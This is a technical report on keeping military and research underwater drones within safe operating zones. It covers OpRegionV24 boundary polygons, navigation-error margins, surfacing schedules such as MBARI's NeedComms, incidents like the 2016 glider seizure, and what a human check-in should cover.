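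In peacetime, operators usually use a notice to mariners to ask ships to keep clear, but cannot force them to. A covert patrol cannot be announced, so its operators have to compensate with depth, distance from traffic or better sensors.

The operating zone should first exclude foreign territorial seas, because a patrol there needs the coastal state's consent. It should then exclude shipping lanes at every depth. A vehicle at 100 m passes well beneath a tanker, but a fault could send it to the surface at any moment. Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* notes that the exclusion zones announced to shipping are usually cylinders with no lower limit, which closes deep water that others could safely use. A cylinder is still the right shape for a vehicle that floats up when it fails.

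The operating zone also excludes fishing grounds, wrecks, oil platforms, firing ranges, cables and pipelines. If the patrol is there to inspect cables or pipelines, a minimum height above the seabed protects them instead.

### Keeping clear of friendly submarines

Two quiet submerged vessels may not detect each other in time to turn away. In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided, although both navies knew of a 1960s procedure for sharing out underwater space. Hydro International attributes the collision to France's absence from NATO's arrangements at the time, the quietness of modern submarines and bad luck.

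NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025) makes a submarine operating authority responsible for preventing such accidents. This command manages the water space for everything operating in it, including UUVs. A Canadian naval officer, in parliamentary evidence published by openparliament.ca, called these authorities the "referee" and said that countries take part voluntarily. According to Hydro International, they work mainly from plans that navies report in advance, and respond by rerouting submarines or advising the navy to change the time or place. They do not usually direct traffic live in the way an air traffic controller does. This suits a UUV with a fixed plan, but a vehicle that has already dived cannot receive a late change.

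The planner should ask the authority for a block of water with a stated area, depth band and period, and set the vehicle's limits inside all three. Depth gives the most dependable separation, because a pressure sensor measures it directly and the error does not build up over time. But a vehicle that floats up after a fault may rise through a submarine's layer, so the authority needs to know what the vehicle does when it fails as well as where it should be. The period also needs slack, because a vehicle that leaves an hour late may be in water that the authority has already given to someone else.

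Hydro International found no equivalent body for civilian users, so a navy cannot assume that the authority knows about a survey company's AUV in the same block.

### How OpRegionV24 enforces a zone

Navies rarely publish the software that keeps their vehicles inside a zone. A good public example is OpRegionV24, part of MIT's MOOS-IvP autonomy package. In MOOS-IvP, separate modules score the possible headings, speeds and depths, and a solver picks the best combination. In *The OpRegionV24 Behavior*, Benjamin describes three nested polygons that the planner draws. The innermost, the core polygon, is the normal working area. If the vehicle leaves the save polygon around it, the software steers the vehicle back. If the vehicle leaves the outermost polygon, the halt polygon, the software stops it.

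The software repeats these steps throughout the mission:

1. Update the vehicle's estimated position, heading, speed and depth, and its height above the seabed if it has a sensor for this.
2. Check the elapsed time against the maximum, then the depth against the maximum, then the height against the minimum, and then whether the position is inside the halt polygon. Stop checking at the first failure.
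3. If a check has failed, post a warning flag for that limit and order an all-stop, which normally ends the mission.
4. If every check has passed and the vehicle is inside the save polygon, leave the steering to other modules.
5. If the vehicle is outside the save polygon, score the headings and speeds that would bring it back.

To steer back, the software gives each heading $\theta$ a score of

$$u(\theta) = 100 \times \frac{r_{\max} - r(\theta)}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

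where $r(\theta)$ is the distance to the save polygon along that heading, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest such distances. The most direct way back scores 100, and a heading that misses the polygon scores zero. The preferred speed is 1 m/s by default. A vehicle heading into a 1 m/s tide at that speed makes no progress, so the planner has to raise it where tides are strong.

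Several other defaults give less protection than a planner might expect. The limits on time, depth and height all default to zero, which disables them. The time limit is particularly worth setting because it works even if the vehicle is wrong about its position. It also limits the area a search party has to cover. At 1.5 m/s, a missing vehicle could be up to 16 km away after three hours and 65 km after twelve, which makes the search area 16 times larger.

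The halt polygon has no effect until the vehicle has been inside it, so the vehicle can travel from its launch point to the patrol area without triggering a stop. But if someone mistypes a coordinate and the vehicle never enters the polygon, the stop boundary never becomes active. A planner who launches the vehicle inside the zone can turn this delay off.

Two short delays filter out false position fixes, which Benjamin describes as relatively common in the early years. The vehicle must be inside the halt polygon for one second before the boundary becomes active, and outside it for half a second before a breach counts. At 1.5 m/s the vehicle travels only 75 cm in half a second, so even a delay of several seconds would add little distance. A short delay cannot filter out a position error that persists.

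The polygons must be convex, with no notches or holes. A planner therefore cannot cut an island out of the middle of the zone, and has to choose an area that misses it or have the vehicle patrol several areas in turn. In the published pseudocode, the software skips the position check if the halt polygon is not convex, so someone should test before launch that the software rejects such a polygon. If the planner sets the save polygon farther out than the halt polygon, the software moves the save polygon in to match without a warning, which leaves the vehicle no room to turn back before it stops.

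The planner can attach an action to each warning flag. In the course lecture *A Deeper Dive Into Behaviors*, Benjamin (2026) attaches an order to surface to a breach of the polygon. Because the software stops checking at the first failure, a vehicle that is both late and outside the polygon posts only the time flag. To make the vehicle surface in every case, the planner must attach the order to all four flags. An operator can reset the module after a breach, but only with a working link. The reset also returns the module to its launch state, in which the halt polygon is normally inactive until the vehicle enters it again.

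### The margin for navigation error

OpRegionV24 compares a single estimated position with the polygons and makes no allowance for error in that estimate. The planner has to build the allowance into the polygons. A simple worst-case margin is

$$M = (e\,v + c)\,t + s,$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $t$ the time since its last outside fix, $e$ the navigation error as a share of distance travelled, and $c$ the speed of any current the vehicle cannot measure. The last term, $s$, covers the error in the last fix and the room the vehicle needs to turn or stop.

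At 1.5 m/s for 3 hours, a vehicle travels 16.2 km. An error of 0.5% of that distance is 81 m, while an unmeasured current of 0.2 m/s carries the vehicle 2,160 m over the same period. Adding the two errors is safer than assuming they cancel, since a current can push the same way for hours. The margin is then about 2.2 km plus $s$, nearly all of it from the current.

Whether the margin must allow for the current depends largely on the vehicle's height above the seabed. A Doppler velocity log measures speed over the ground by bouncing sound off the bottom, so its readings already include the effect of the current. Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* that the log can lose the echo when the vehicle is too high above the bottom or the bottom is soft. The same vehicle may therefore need a margin of 81 m plus $s$ on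 a low survey and over 2 km in mid-water.

An error of 0.5% is hard to achieve even with a working Doppler log. *BeamsNet* (2022) puts the accuracy of a Doppler log at about 0.2% of speed, which leaves room for a heading error of only about a quarter of a degree. Results for whole vehicles vary widely. In *Unscented Kalman Filtering on Manifolds for AUV Navigation* (2022), a Virginia Tech vehicle finished a 9.4 km lake run with an error of 6.64 m, but a boat was sending it a ranging signal every 15 seconds. The paper warns that the result is not a statistical measure of performance. *A Deep Learning Approach To Dead-Reckoning Navigation For Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021) reports a much larger error for Tethys, a long-range research AUV that gets occasional GPS fixes. Zhou and colleagues had even worse results with a low-cost vehicle on runs of 6 to 10 minutes, in currents of only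 about 5 cm/s.

| Navigation | Error as a share of distance | Error at that rate over 16.2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler log and ranging signals from a boat, one lake run | 0.071% | 12 m |
| Figure assumed in the example | 0.5% | 81 m |
| Tethys, Doppler log and occasional GPS fixes | 3–4% | 490–650 m |
| Low-cost vehicle with Doppler log (Zhou and colleagues) | 5–10% | 810–1,620 m |

Without a Doppler log or other aid, Zhou and colleagues put the drift at up to several kilometres per hour.

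A good navigation record may also reflect easier conditions than those on a patrol. Moline, Blackwell and colleagues, in *Remote Environmental Monitoring Units* (2005), reported errors consistently below 10 m for a small REMUS vehicle, based on 37 missions. But the vehicle ran 565 of its 766 km outside the range of its acoustic beacons, where the researchers could not reliably check its position, so the figure covers only the remaining 201 km. Its compass was accurate to about 2.3 degrees, and a persistent error of that size would put the vehicle 650 m off course after 16.2 km.

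The vehicle's own drift tests should cover the full period between fixes, and the planner should use one of the worst runs, not the average. The halt polygon goes at least the margin $M$ inside the line that the vehicle must not cross. The save polygon goes farther in, by at least the distance the vehicle needs to turn around. OpRegionV24 can also expand the core by fixed distances to build the two outer polygons. The manual's example uses 5 and 15 m, which would be far too little for a vehicle that has been submerged for three hours.

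### When stopping is dangerous

A UUV that loses thrust may float, sink or drift, whereas a robot on land usually stays where it stops. Many UUVs are slightly buoyant so that they surface if the power fails. If one stops under a shipping lane, it then rises unlit into the path of ships. The European Defence Agency lists a vehicle lying "dead in water" as a hazard in its own right, since a ship may hit it or have an accident avoiding it. The agency recommends that the vehicle show the day and night signals for a craft that cannot manoeuvre, and that its operators notify others and recover it quickly.

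A vehicle may also sink if it floods or moves into fresher, and therefore less dense, water. A 1% drop in water density reduces the lift on a 19-tonne vehicle such as Excalibur by about 190 kg, which may exceed its reserve of buoyancy.

A vehicle floating in a current of 0.2 m/s drifts 17 km in a day. If it starts just outside a 22 km territorial sea, that drift could carry it most of the way to the coast, and the coastal state may not regard its arrival as an accident. The Standard's *Philippines recovers suspected Chinese submarine drone* reports that Filipino fishermen found a torpedo-shaped drone floating about 9 km off the province of Masbate, and that police linked its markings to a Chinese underwater navigation and communication system. The Maritime Executive's *China Claims Discovery of Seabed Spying Devices* reports that China's security ministry has described devices that drift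 with the current near China's shores as foreign "spies".

The European Defence Agency's list of abort options therefore goes beyond a full stop. It includes shutting down selected systems, dropping anchor, manoeuvring and going to an emergency position. Operators should be able to reprogram the sequence for each mission and area. For a patrol, reasonable choices would be:

| Limit reached | First response | What could go wrong |
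|---|---|---|
| Save polygon | Turn back, fast enough to beat the current | The vehicle runs out of room to turn |
| Halt polygon | Return to a preset holding point | A bad position estimate takes it farther out |
| Maximum depth | Climb, and drop ballast if it keeps sinking | It rises into a submarine's layer |
| Minimum height above the seabed | Climb | A faulty sensor gives a false height |
| Maximum time | Go to the recovery point and surface | The battery is too low to get there |
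| Navigation error above the margin | Surface for a fix in the nearest clear water | There is traffic overhead |

If the vehicle has crossed the halt polygon and its position estimate is in doubt, getting a position fix is more useful than heading for a holding point it may be unable to find. An armed vehicle that reaches any of these limits should lock its weapons before doing anything else.

### The glider seizure of 2016

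A vehicle can stay within every boundary and still cause an incident. On 15 December 2016, the US Navy survey ship Bowditch was recovering two ocean gliders about 50 nautical miles (93 km) northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them (Cronk, 2016, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*). The whole incident took place within 500 yards (about 460 m). The Americans demanded the glider back by radio, but the Chinese crew replied only that they were returning to normal operations.

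Nothing suggests a navigation failure. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) says that the glider had just completed its pre-programmed route and was returning to the ship. It was well outside any territorial sea, and OpRegionV24 would have detected no breach. According to The Maritime Executive, a label in English identified the glider as US property and said not to remove it from the water.

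The US and Chinese governments disagreed about whether the glider should have been there. The United States said it was operating lawfully in international waters. China called the glider's deployment part of a long-running US military effort, as Laura Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post. According to CBS News' *U.S. underwater drone seized by China, Pentagon says*, an analyst at CSIS placed the seizure inside an exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles where a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. States disagree about whether foreign navies may survey there without consent.

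A planner should therefore ask who else operates in the area and what they object to, as well as where the legal boundaries are. In disputed waters, the recovery point may matter more than the patrol route, because a vehicle waiting at the surface is easy to take. The European Defence Agency suggests that a vehicle could loiter underwater until the recovery ship orders it to surface, so the ship could wait for others to leave. It also recommends encrypting or erasing data in case of theft. The glider cost about $150,000 and gathered unclassified data, so its loss was tolerable. An owner who could not accept such a loss should choose a different area.

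### Keeping to a boundary without a reliable position

A vehicle can stay inside a boundary without knowing its exact position if it has a reliable upper limit on the error in its estimated position. If the true position is within 2.2 km of the estimate, a vehicle whose estimate stays more than 2.2 km inside the boundary has not crossed it. Once the error could exceed the margin, the vehicle has to get a position fix or end the patrol.

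The objection is stronger when something goes wrong. A stuck compass or an unusually strong current can make the error larger than the planner allowed for, while the software continues to report no problem. The vehicle can detect some of these faults, for example by comparing the measured water depth with the chart, but this check is less useful over a flat seabed, where the depth is much the same everywhere.

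The time limit still works in that case. A vehicle that cannot exceed 1.5 m/s, in a current of at most 0.2 m/s, can be no more than 18.4 km from its last fix after three hours, even if its compass is wrong. If the nearest foreign territorial sea is 25 km from the point where it dived, no steering error can take it there within the three hours. If it then surfaces and drifts straight towards that boundary, its operators have about nine hours to collect it before it crosses.

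## Choosing how often the vehicle surfaces

A three-hour limit on time without a position fix protects a boundary only if the vehicle surfaces after three hours and gets its fix. Waves may wash over the aerial, or the satellite link may be down. The planner therefore needs to know both the surfacing interval and the longest time the operators could go without hearing from the vehicle, which can be several times as long.

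### What surfacing provides and what it costs

At the surface, a vehicle can use the radio links that seawater blocks. It gets a GPS fix and reports to its operators, who can send new orders or collect it. A log from Rutgers (2024), an American university that operates ocean gliders, shows one such contact. The glider had surfaced because it had not communicated for some time, and it would dive again without further orders in 475 seconds, or about eight minutes. Until then, its operators could end the mission, add five minutes at the surface, ask for log files, or make the glider reload the files that set its route, dives and surfacings.

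Surfacing for new orders is more useful when conditions change quickly. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) describes a fleet of gliders that surfaced every two hours to receive new waypoints from a central computer. A similar system, tested in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts, in 2006, coordinated its vehicles well in weak tides but much less well in strong ones. Tidal currents can reverse in about six hours, so a two-hour-old plan may already be poor.

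Surfacing also takes time and energy, and the vehicle loses some of the benefit on the way back down. *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2023) points out that when a vehicle dives deep, its position estimate may have drifted significantly by the time it reaches its working depth. Waiting at the surface is also risky. In the University of East Anglia's *The dangerous life of ocean gliders*, a scientist recalls that a glider is vulnerable if it surfaces long before the recovery ship arrives. Two of the team's gliders had called in every few hours until they were told to surface for recovery, but no calls came when the ship reached them among large ice floes.

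The collision risk depends on the size of both vessels. Drücker, Steglich and colleagues (2015), in *Finite element damage analysis of an underwater glider–ship collision*, simulated a 52 kg glider hitting a 12 m fibreglass motor yacht. Above 7.5 m/s (14.6 knots) the glider went through the hull. A large steel ship would be undamaged and would probably destroy the glider. The simulation is of little use for predicting the damage from a 19-tonne vehicle such as Excalibur, although a vehicle that heavy would presumably go through a small boat's hull at a lower speed.

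For the probability of a collision, Merckelbach (2011) divides the sea into squares and uses a simple product:

$$p = \rho\tau \times \frac{B}{L} \times \psi.$$

Here $\rho\tau$ is the chance that a ship is in the same square as the vehicle while the vehicle crosses it, $B/L$ is the ship's width divided by the width of the square, and $\psi$ is the chance that the vehicle is too shallow to pass under the hull. For a ship 30 m wide in a square 1 km wide, $B/L$ is 3%. The planner can reduce $\rho$ by choosing quieter water and $\psi$ by having the vehicle surface less often. The formula assumes that ships and surfacings are independent, so it will underestimate the risk if the vehicle tends to surface where traffic is heaviest.

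### MIT's periodic-surfacing behavior

MIT's MOOS-IvP package, which includes the zone software OpRegionV24, also has a module called BHV_PeriodicSurface. In its manual, MIT describes four states:

1. **Waiting.** A clock counts down from the interval that the planner has set.
2. **Ascending.** The clock has reached zero, and the module steers the vehicle upwards. It reduces the speed to zero at a chosen depth, and the vehicle floats up the rest of the way.
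3. **At the surface.** The vehicle waits for a chosen event, by default a GPS fix, or until it reaches a maximum time.
4. **Ascending blocked.** The clock has reached zero, but another condition forbids surfacing.

*Augmenting the Helm with Third Party Behaviors* (Benjamin, 2024) gives a classroom example in which the vehicle waits 200 seconds between surfacings and then up to 600 seconds at the surface for a position fix. If every fix took the full 600 seconds, the vehicle would spend nearly three-quarters of its time at the surface, so these values are unsuitable for a patrol plan.

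The default event, a GPS fix, matters more than the numbers because it restarts the clock even if no human has received a report. As supplied, the module therefore controls navigation error, not time without human contact. The planner can change this by naming a different event, such as the arrival of an operator's message. The name is case-sensitive, and if it does not match the one the communications software uses, the vehicle will never register the event and will wait out the maximum time at every surfacing.

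The blocked state is useful under a shipping lane or an ice floe, where surfacing on schedule would be dangerous. It can also interrupt an ascent that has already begun. But the manual's settings don't limit how long the block may last or how long an ascent may take. A condition that never clears could keep the vehicle down until its battery runs low. A vehicle that has taken on water might stop just below the surface, because it relies on its buoyancy for the last few metres. The planner should add a separate timer that sends the vehicle to unobstructed water if the block lasts too long, and another that drops ballast if an ascent takes too long.

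The solver also weighs the surfacing module against the other active modules. If a depth-keeping module carries more weight, the vehicle may not surface at all. The simplest fix is to switch off depth-keeping during the ascent, and a short test in shallow water will show whether this works.

### MBARI's NeedComms routine

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California operates long-range research AUVs of the Tethys class. According to MBARI's *Long-range AUV (LRAUV)*, eight of these vehicles have spent more than 36,000 hours offshore, and they can work without a support ship. Dozens of their missions use a surfacing routine called NeedComms. In MBARI's *Insert/NeedComms.tl* (2024), it runs as follows with the default settings:

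1. Start when more than an hour has passed since the last position fix and the vehicle's nose is pointing up. If the nose is still down after 70 minutes, start anyway.
2. Drive to the surface at 1 m/s with the nose 20 degrees up, for at most 25 minutes.
3. Wait up to 7 minutes for a GPS fix.
4. Try to make contact for up to 30 minutes.
5. Wait up to 7 minutes for a second fix.
6. Hand control back to the mission, which dives again whether or not anyone has made contact.

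The first step allows 10 minutes because these vehicles often take samples while moving up and down in a sawtooth pattern, and an early ascent would cut a dive short. The second fix corrects for drift at the surface. In a current of 0.2 m/s, a vehicle that spends 30 minutes trying to make contact drifts 360 m.

A research vehicle can reasonably dive again after it fails to make contact. The cause may be a rough sea or a busy satellite, and another attempt an hour later may well succeed. Meanwhile the vehicle collects data and stays out of the way of ships. If a patrol vehicle does the same, it continues for at least another hour on orders that may be outdated, with nobody knowing where it is.

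The timer runs from the last position fix rather than the last completed contact because, according to MBARI, the software records a contact only once the vehicle has cleared its whole message queue. If the timer ran from completed contacts, a vehicle with a long queue would reach the 30-minute limit and dive with messages still queued. It would already be overdue for its next contact, so it would resurface partway through its first dive, making the 30-minute limit useless. MBARI's wording is ambiguous and could be read as describing the present routine, but this sequence only makes sense for a timer based on completed contacts.

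Starting the timer at the GPS fix prevents this but introduces a different flaw. Getting a fix doesn't require transmitting, so a vehicle with a broken satellite transmitter can still get one. Each fix resets the timer, and the vehicle dives for another full interval as though the contact had succeeded. NeedComms also does not count failed contacts, so the vehicle will repeat this cycle until the mission ends unless another part of the mission intervenes.

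MBARI uses a different timer for a vehicle that drifts at the surface with its GPS on all the time. Constant fixes would keep resetting the NeedComms timer, so the routine would never start. MBARI's *Drift surface gps.xml* (2024) therefore measures time from the last completed contact. Twelve minutes after that contact, the vehicle tries to communicate for two minutes. If that fails, it takes a fix and tries again immediately, since a vehicle already at the surface loses nothing by retrying.

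A patrol vehicle needs both timers. The first runs from the last position fix and limits navigation error, and the second runs from the last completed contact and limits how long the vehicle operates without a human decision. The check-in rules determine what the human must decide at that contact and what the vehicle should do when the second timer runs out. The software should record an operator's decision separately from the message queue, so that a backlog of sensor data cannot make a successful check-in look like a failed one.

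### The longest silence

The published timeouts give the longest gap between one completed contact and the next:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Second position fix after the last contact | 7 min |
| Interval, including the 10-minute pitch allowance | 70 min |
| Ascent | 25 min |
| First position fix | 7 min |
| Contact attempt | 30 min |
| **Total** | **139 min** |

So even if nothing fails, the nominal hour can become 2 hours 19 minutes. If the first contact attempt fails, the vehicle repeats all five stages, and the gap between contacts grows to 278 minutes (4 hours 38 minutes), or 271 minutes if measured from the position fix that follows the last contact. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle could travel 25 km in 278 minutes, compared with 5.4 km in the nominal hour.

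This calculation assumes that the vehicle reaches the surface within its 25 minutes, every fix arrives just before its timeout, the second contact attempt succeeds at the last moment, and nothing else in the mission triggers an earlier contact. The gap is shorter in a more ordinary failure. If the vehicle takes 5 minutes to surface from about 100 m and gets each fix within a minute, one failed contact leaves a gap of roughly three hours.

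The longest silence can occur only if GPS is working. If the vehicle gets no fix during a failed surfacing, the timer does not reset, so the condition that starts the routine is still met when the routine ends. The vehicle should then try again at once instead of diving for another hour.

More generally, if $T$ is the interval, $a$ is the sum of the other delays and $k$ is the number of failed contacts in a row, the longest silence is

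$$S = (k+1)(T+a).$$

For NeedComms, $a$ is 79 minutes, which is longer than the interval. If a commander insists on hearing from the vehicle within three hours even after one failed contact, the interval would have to be 11 minutes with the default timeouts. For a vehicle patrolling at 100 m, the planner could cut the timeouts to 10 minutes for the ascent, 3 minutes for each fix and 10 minutes for the contact attempt, and drop the pitch allowance. This would reduce $a$ to 26 minutes and allow an interval of 64 minutes. Shorter attempts fail more often, so the planner needs sea trials to find out how long a contact usually takes in rough weather.

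The defaults also differ between versions of the routine. MBARI's *NeedComms* allows 1,000 seconds for the ascent instead of 1,500. A vehicle travelling at 1 m/s and climbing at 20 degrees can rise about 510 m in 1,500 seconds, but only 340 m in 1,000. MBARI's *_examples/NeedComms.tl* sets the interval to three hours. With that interval and the other timeouts unchanged, one failed contact can produce a silence of 8 hours 38 minutes. A reviewer should therefore calculate from the settings on the vehicle, not from the manual.

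### What each interval costs

If each surfacing takes a time $s$, the vehicle spends a share

$$\frac{s}{T+s}$$

of its patrol on surfacing. Drücker and colleagues report that gliders usually stay up for about 20 minutes to transfer data, which is a fair starting value for $s$.

| Interval $T$ | Share of time spent surfacing | Surfacings per day | Growth in position error between fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
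| 1 hour | 25% | 18 | 0.7 km |
| 3 hours | 10% | 7 | 2.2 km |
| 12 hours | 2.7% | 2 | 9.0 km |

The last column uses the earlier example of a vehicle moving in mid-water at 1.5 m/s. A vehicle whose Doppler log can track the seabed does not need to surface often for navigation.

Lengthening the interval between surfacings from one hour to three saves 15 percentage points of patrol time. Going from three hours to twelve saves only another 7 and quadruples both the position error and the age of the orders. About three hours is therefore a sensible first guess for a vehicle that must navigate without a seabed echo, unless it needs a longer interval because of secrecy or heavy traffic overhead. The chosen interval still has to pass the calculation of the longest silence.

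The 20-minute figure covers only time at the surface. For a vehicle that works at 100 m, climbing and diving add about 10 minutes, which raises the three shares to 33%, 14% and 4%. If the satellite link is down, a vehicle running NeedComms can spend up to 69 minutes on each surfacing and only 70 minutes between surfacings, so it could spend about half its patrol on failed attempts to make contact.

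The share of time the vehicle spends near the surface also gives a rough value for $\psi$ in Merckelbach's formula, if the vehicle otherwise stays well below the deepest hull. Surfacing every hour carries about nine times the collision risk of surfacing every 12 hours in the same traffic. The surfacing point is worth choosing as carefully as the interval, because moving it out of a shipping lane may reduce the risk just as much without lengthening the time between contacts.

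### The objection that surfacing gives the vehicle away

Navies have a strong reason to avoid frequent surfacing. A vehicle with its aerial above the water is visible to people and radar, and its transmissions may reveal its position to anyone with a suitable receiver. If, for illustration, each surfacing had an independent 2% chance of being noticed, the chance of at least one detection in a day would be about 38% when surfacing every hour, 15% every three hours and 4% every twelve hours. Near a hostile patrol ship, the chance per surfacing could be much higher, and the surfacings would not be independent.

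Surfacing at regular intervals makes the vehicle easier to find. Someone who sees it twice, an hour apart, can guess when it will next appear, and at 1.5 m/s it will be within 5.4 km of the last sighting, plus any drift. The planner can shorten each interval by a random amount, but not lengthen it.

Crewed submarines deal with the same problem by moving away before they communicate. The Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine force, calls this practice very successful, although the submarine has to leave its station. A slow UUV would lose much more time this way. At 1.5 m/s, it would need 3.7 hours to travel 10 km from its patrol area and back. Even with a 12-hour interval, it would spend about a quarter of its time on contacts, the same share as a vehicle that surfaces on the spot every hour.

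Surfacing can reveal a vehicle's position, and how much that matters depends on the patrol. A vehicle that inspects cables in its own country's waters may lose nothing if others see it, and a visible patrol might deter interference. If a covert vehicle is seen near a foreign coast, its mission could fail and the vehicle could be lost. But while a vehicle stays hidden, its navigation error still grows and its orders can go out of date. If it must stay hidden for 12 hours, its zone and orders have to be safe for that long, plus the time that failed contacts could add. For an armed vehicle, that may mean keeping its weapons locked for most of the patrol.

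### Alternatives to surfacing

Several other methods can carry some of the same information. Only some of them let a human both receive a report and send an order:

| Method | Can a human receive a report? | Can a human send an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic relay | Yes, a short one | Yes, if the relay works in both directions |
| Released buoy | Yes | Usually not |
| Towed buoy | Yes | Yes |
| Low-frequency broadcast | No | Yes, a very short one |
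| Surfacing triggered by events | Yes, once the vehicle is up | Yes, once the vehicle is up |

An acoustic relay is a boat, seabed station or second uncrewed vehicle that exchanges sound signals with the patrol vehicle and passes the messages on by radio or cable. It can also supply position fixes, but only while the patrol vehicle is within acoustic range. In *BIND-USBL* (2026), a surface vehicle with an acoustic range of 50 m supported three AUVs that were surveying an area 140 m across. One AUV left the covered area almost immediately and received only 19 fixes. In another arrangement, an AUV received no fixes and ended up 11.1 m off its track. Rotating the formation of the supporting vehicles by 30 degrees, with the same equipment, raised the number of fixes to 71 and cut the error to 1.37 m. Patrols use longer-range modems but cover much larger areas, so a relay still has to follow the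 vehicle, or the vehicle has to come within its range on schedule.

Acoustic signals can also be detected or intercepted, and *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) warns that jamming and echoes can disrupt acoustic positioning. Strachan's *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets* discusses ways to make underwater signals harder to detect or intercept, a goal militaries have pursued for radio and radar for decades. A relay at the surface is also visible, but it shifts the exposure to a different and perhaps cheaper vehicle, some distance from the patrol.

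A released buoy floats up, transmits a stored report and then usually sinks or drifts away. The vehicle can be several kilometres away by the time the buoy transmits, which helps hide its position. But each report uses up a buoy, and operators cannot send an order back to the vehicle unless the buoy also has an acoustic link. Released buoys are therefore better for raising an alarm than for checking in.

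A towed buoy holds an aerial at the surface on a cable, so a human can monitor the vehicle and send orders while it stays submerged. This comes closest of all these methods to continuous control. The cable adds drag, limits depth and can catch in fishing gear, and the buoy is visible while it is at the surface. A vehicle could raise the buoy only for scheduled contacts, without bringing its whole hull into the path of ships.

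Low-frequency radio broadcasts can reach a submerged vehicle and reduce the harm from outdated orders, but they cannot replace a check-in because they give the vehicle no way to reply. Without them, submarines have to slow down and come near the surface to receive conventional radio, as The National Interest's *U.S. Navy Submarines Have One Big Problem That Isn't Easy to Fix* explains. The US Navy's extremely-low-frequency system, which closed in 2004, transmitted at 76 Hz, where the skin depth of seawater is nearly 30 m. It reached submarines at patrol depth but needed about 15 minutes to send three letters. That is enough for a prearranged code that means "return" or "lock weapons", but the operators would not know whether the vehicle had received it, or what the vehicle's position and condition were.

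With event-triggered surfacing, the vehicle comes up when its position error approaches the safety margin, when a fault appears, or when it finds something worth reporting. *When to Localize?* (Williams, Torshizi and Tokekar, 2024) tested a planner that repeatedly chooses between moving on and surfacing for a position fix. The planner tracks 1,000 possible positions, simulates what could happen next from each, and tries to surface as rarely as possible while no more than 10% of those positions lead to a collision.

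The researchers ran each method 100 times in each of three simulated environments, one based on a map of the coast of St Thomas in the US Virgin Islands. Fixed schedules, which surfaced the vehicle after every one, two or three moves, would have brought it up in shipping lanes in two of the environments. The planner never surfaced the vehicle in a lane. But where two lanes lay close together, the vehicle made 12 or more consecutive moves without a position fix, and the average collision figure exceeded the 10% limit because the vehicle could no longer avoid underwater obstacles reliably. The researchers also gave the planner the locations of all the lanes and obstacles in advance, and it needed a lot of computing time.

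These results support letting a vehicle adjust its surfacing to the traffic and its own position error, but not letting it decide how long humans can go without a report. A vehicle with excellent navigation might not need a position fix all day, and a stuck sensor might hide a fault that should have made it surface. Events should therefore be able to trigger an earlier surfacing but never delay one past a fixed maximum interval. If traffic blocks the ascent at the end of that interval, the vehicle should head for a surfacing point that the planner has already chosen away from traffic.

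## Deciding what a human check-in must cover and what happens if it is missed

A vehicle that surfaces on time gives its operators a chance to intervene, but someone still has to read its report and decide whether to do so. People use "check-in" for several kinds of contact, some of which involve no human decision. For example, a vehicle that sends its position every hour would keep patrolling even if no one ashore was reading the messages.

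### Position signals, health reports and decisions

An automatic position signal carries the vehicle's position and the time. A health report adds the battery level, any faults and the state of the weapons. A human check-in also requires a person to read the report and decide whether the mission may continue.

| Contact | Hazards it reduces | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Position signal | Losing the vehicle; straying out of the zone unnoticed | Hidden faults, outdated orders, attacks on the wrong vessel |
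| Health report | Flooding, a low battery or a failed sensor going unnoticed | Outdated orders, attacks on the wrong vessel |
| Human decision | Outdated orders; an incident getting worse | Anything that happens before the next contact |

A submerged vehicle can send its position and health by sound if a receiver is nearby. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a planned British trial in which a 12 m uncrewed boat will launch several 4-foot (1.2 m) sail-powered boats to pick up signals from the submersible Excalibur. The small boats only receive signals, so operators can use them to confirm that the vehicle is where it should be, but not to send it a decision.

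A health report showing that a vehicle has failed helps only if someone friendly can reach the vehicle first. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured an American Dive-LD, a 5.8 m UUV built by Anduril, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon replied that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, according to Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A US spokesperson described it as "dead in the water" before the Iranians recovered it, according to Outlook India's *Iran Says It Captured US Submarine Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*.

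### What the vehicle reports and what the operator decides

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises operators to consider an uncrewed system unsafe until they have verified that it is safe. This expressly includes systems that have been out of communication, so it applies to a UUV at every check-in. An operator who follows this advice will treat a blank field in a check-in report as a fault.

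A useful report would contain:

- the estimated position, its likely error and the time of the last fix;
- the battery level and the energy needed to reach the recovery point;
- faults, and any limit the vehicle has reached since the last contact;
- the state of the weapons, taken from a sensor on the lock and not from the command to lock it;
- the time left on each permission, and the number of the last order the vehicle accepted;
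- a short list of vessels it has detected.

All this fits into about 200 bytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s and 16 seconds at 100 bit/s.

The vehicle's report shows whether it is able to continue, but the decision to let it continue depends mostly on things the operator learns elsewhere, such as a ceasefire, a rescue, a change in the submarine plan or the movement of a fishing fleet. The operator therefore needs a current picture of the patrol area alongside the report. The low-bandwidth link to the vehicle does not prevent this, because the information comes from other sources.

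The link matters when the decision concerns a target. If the vehicle sends only "warship, 90% confidence", the operator has nothing to check, and approval just repeats the software's judgement. The weapons should stay locked unless the operator can examine the underlying sensor data and compare it with another source.

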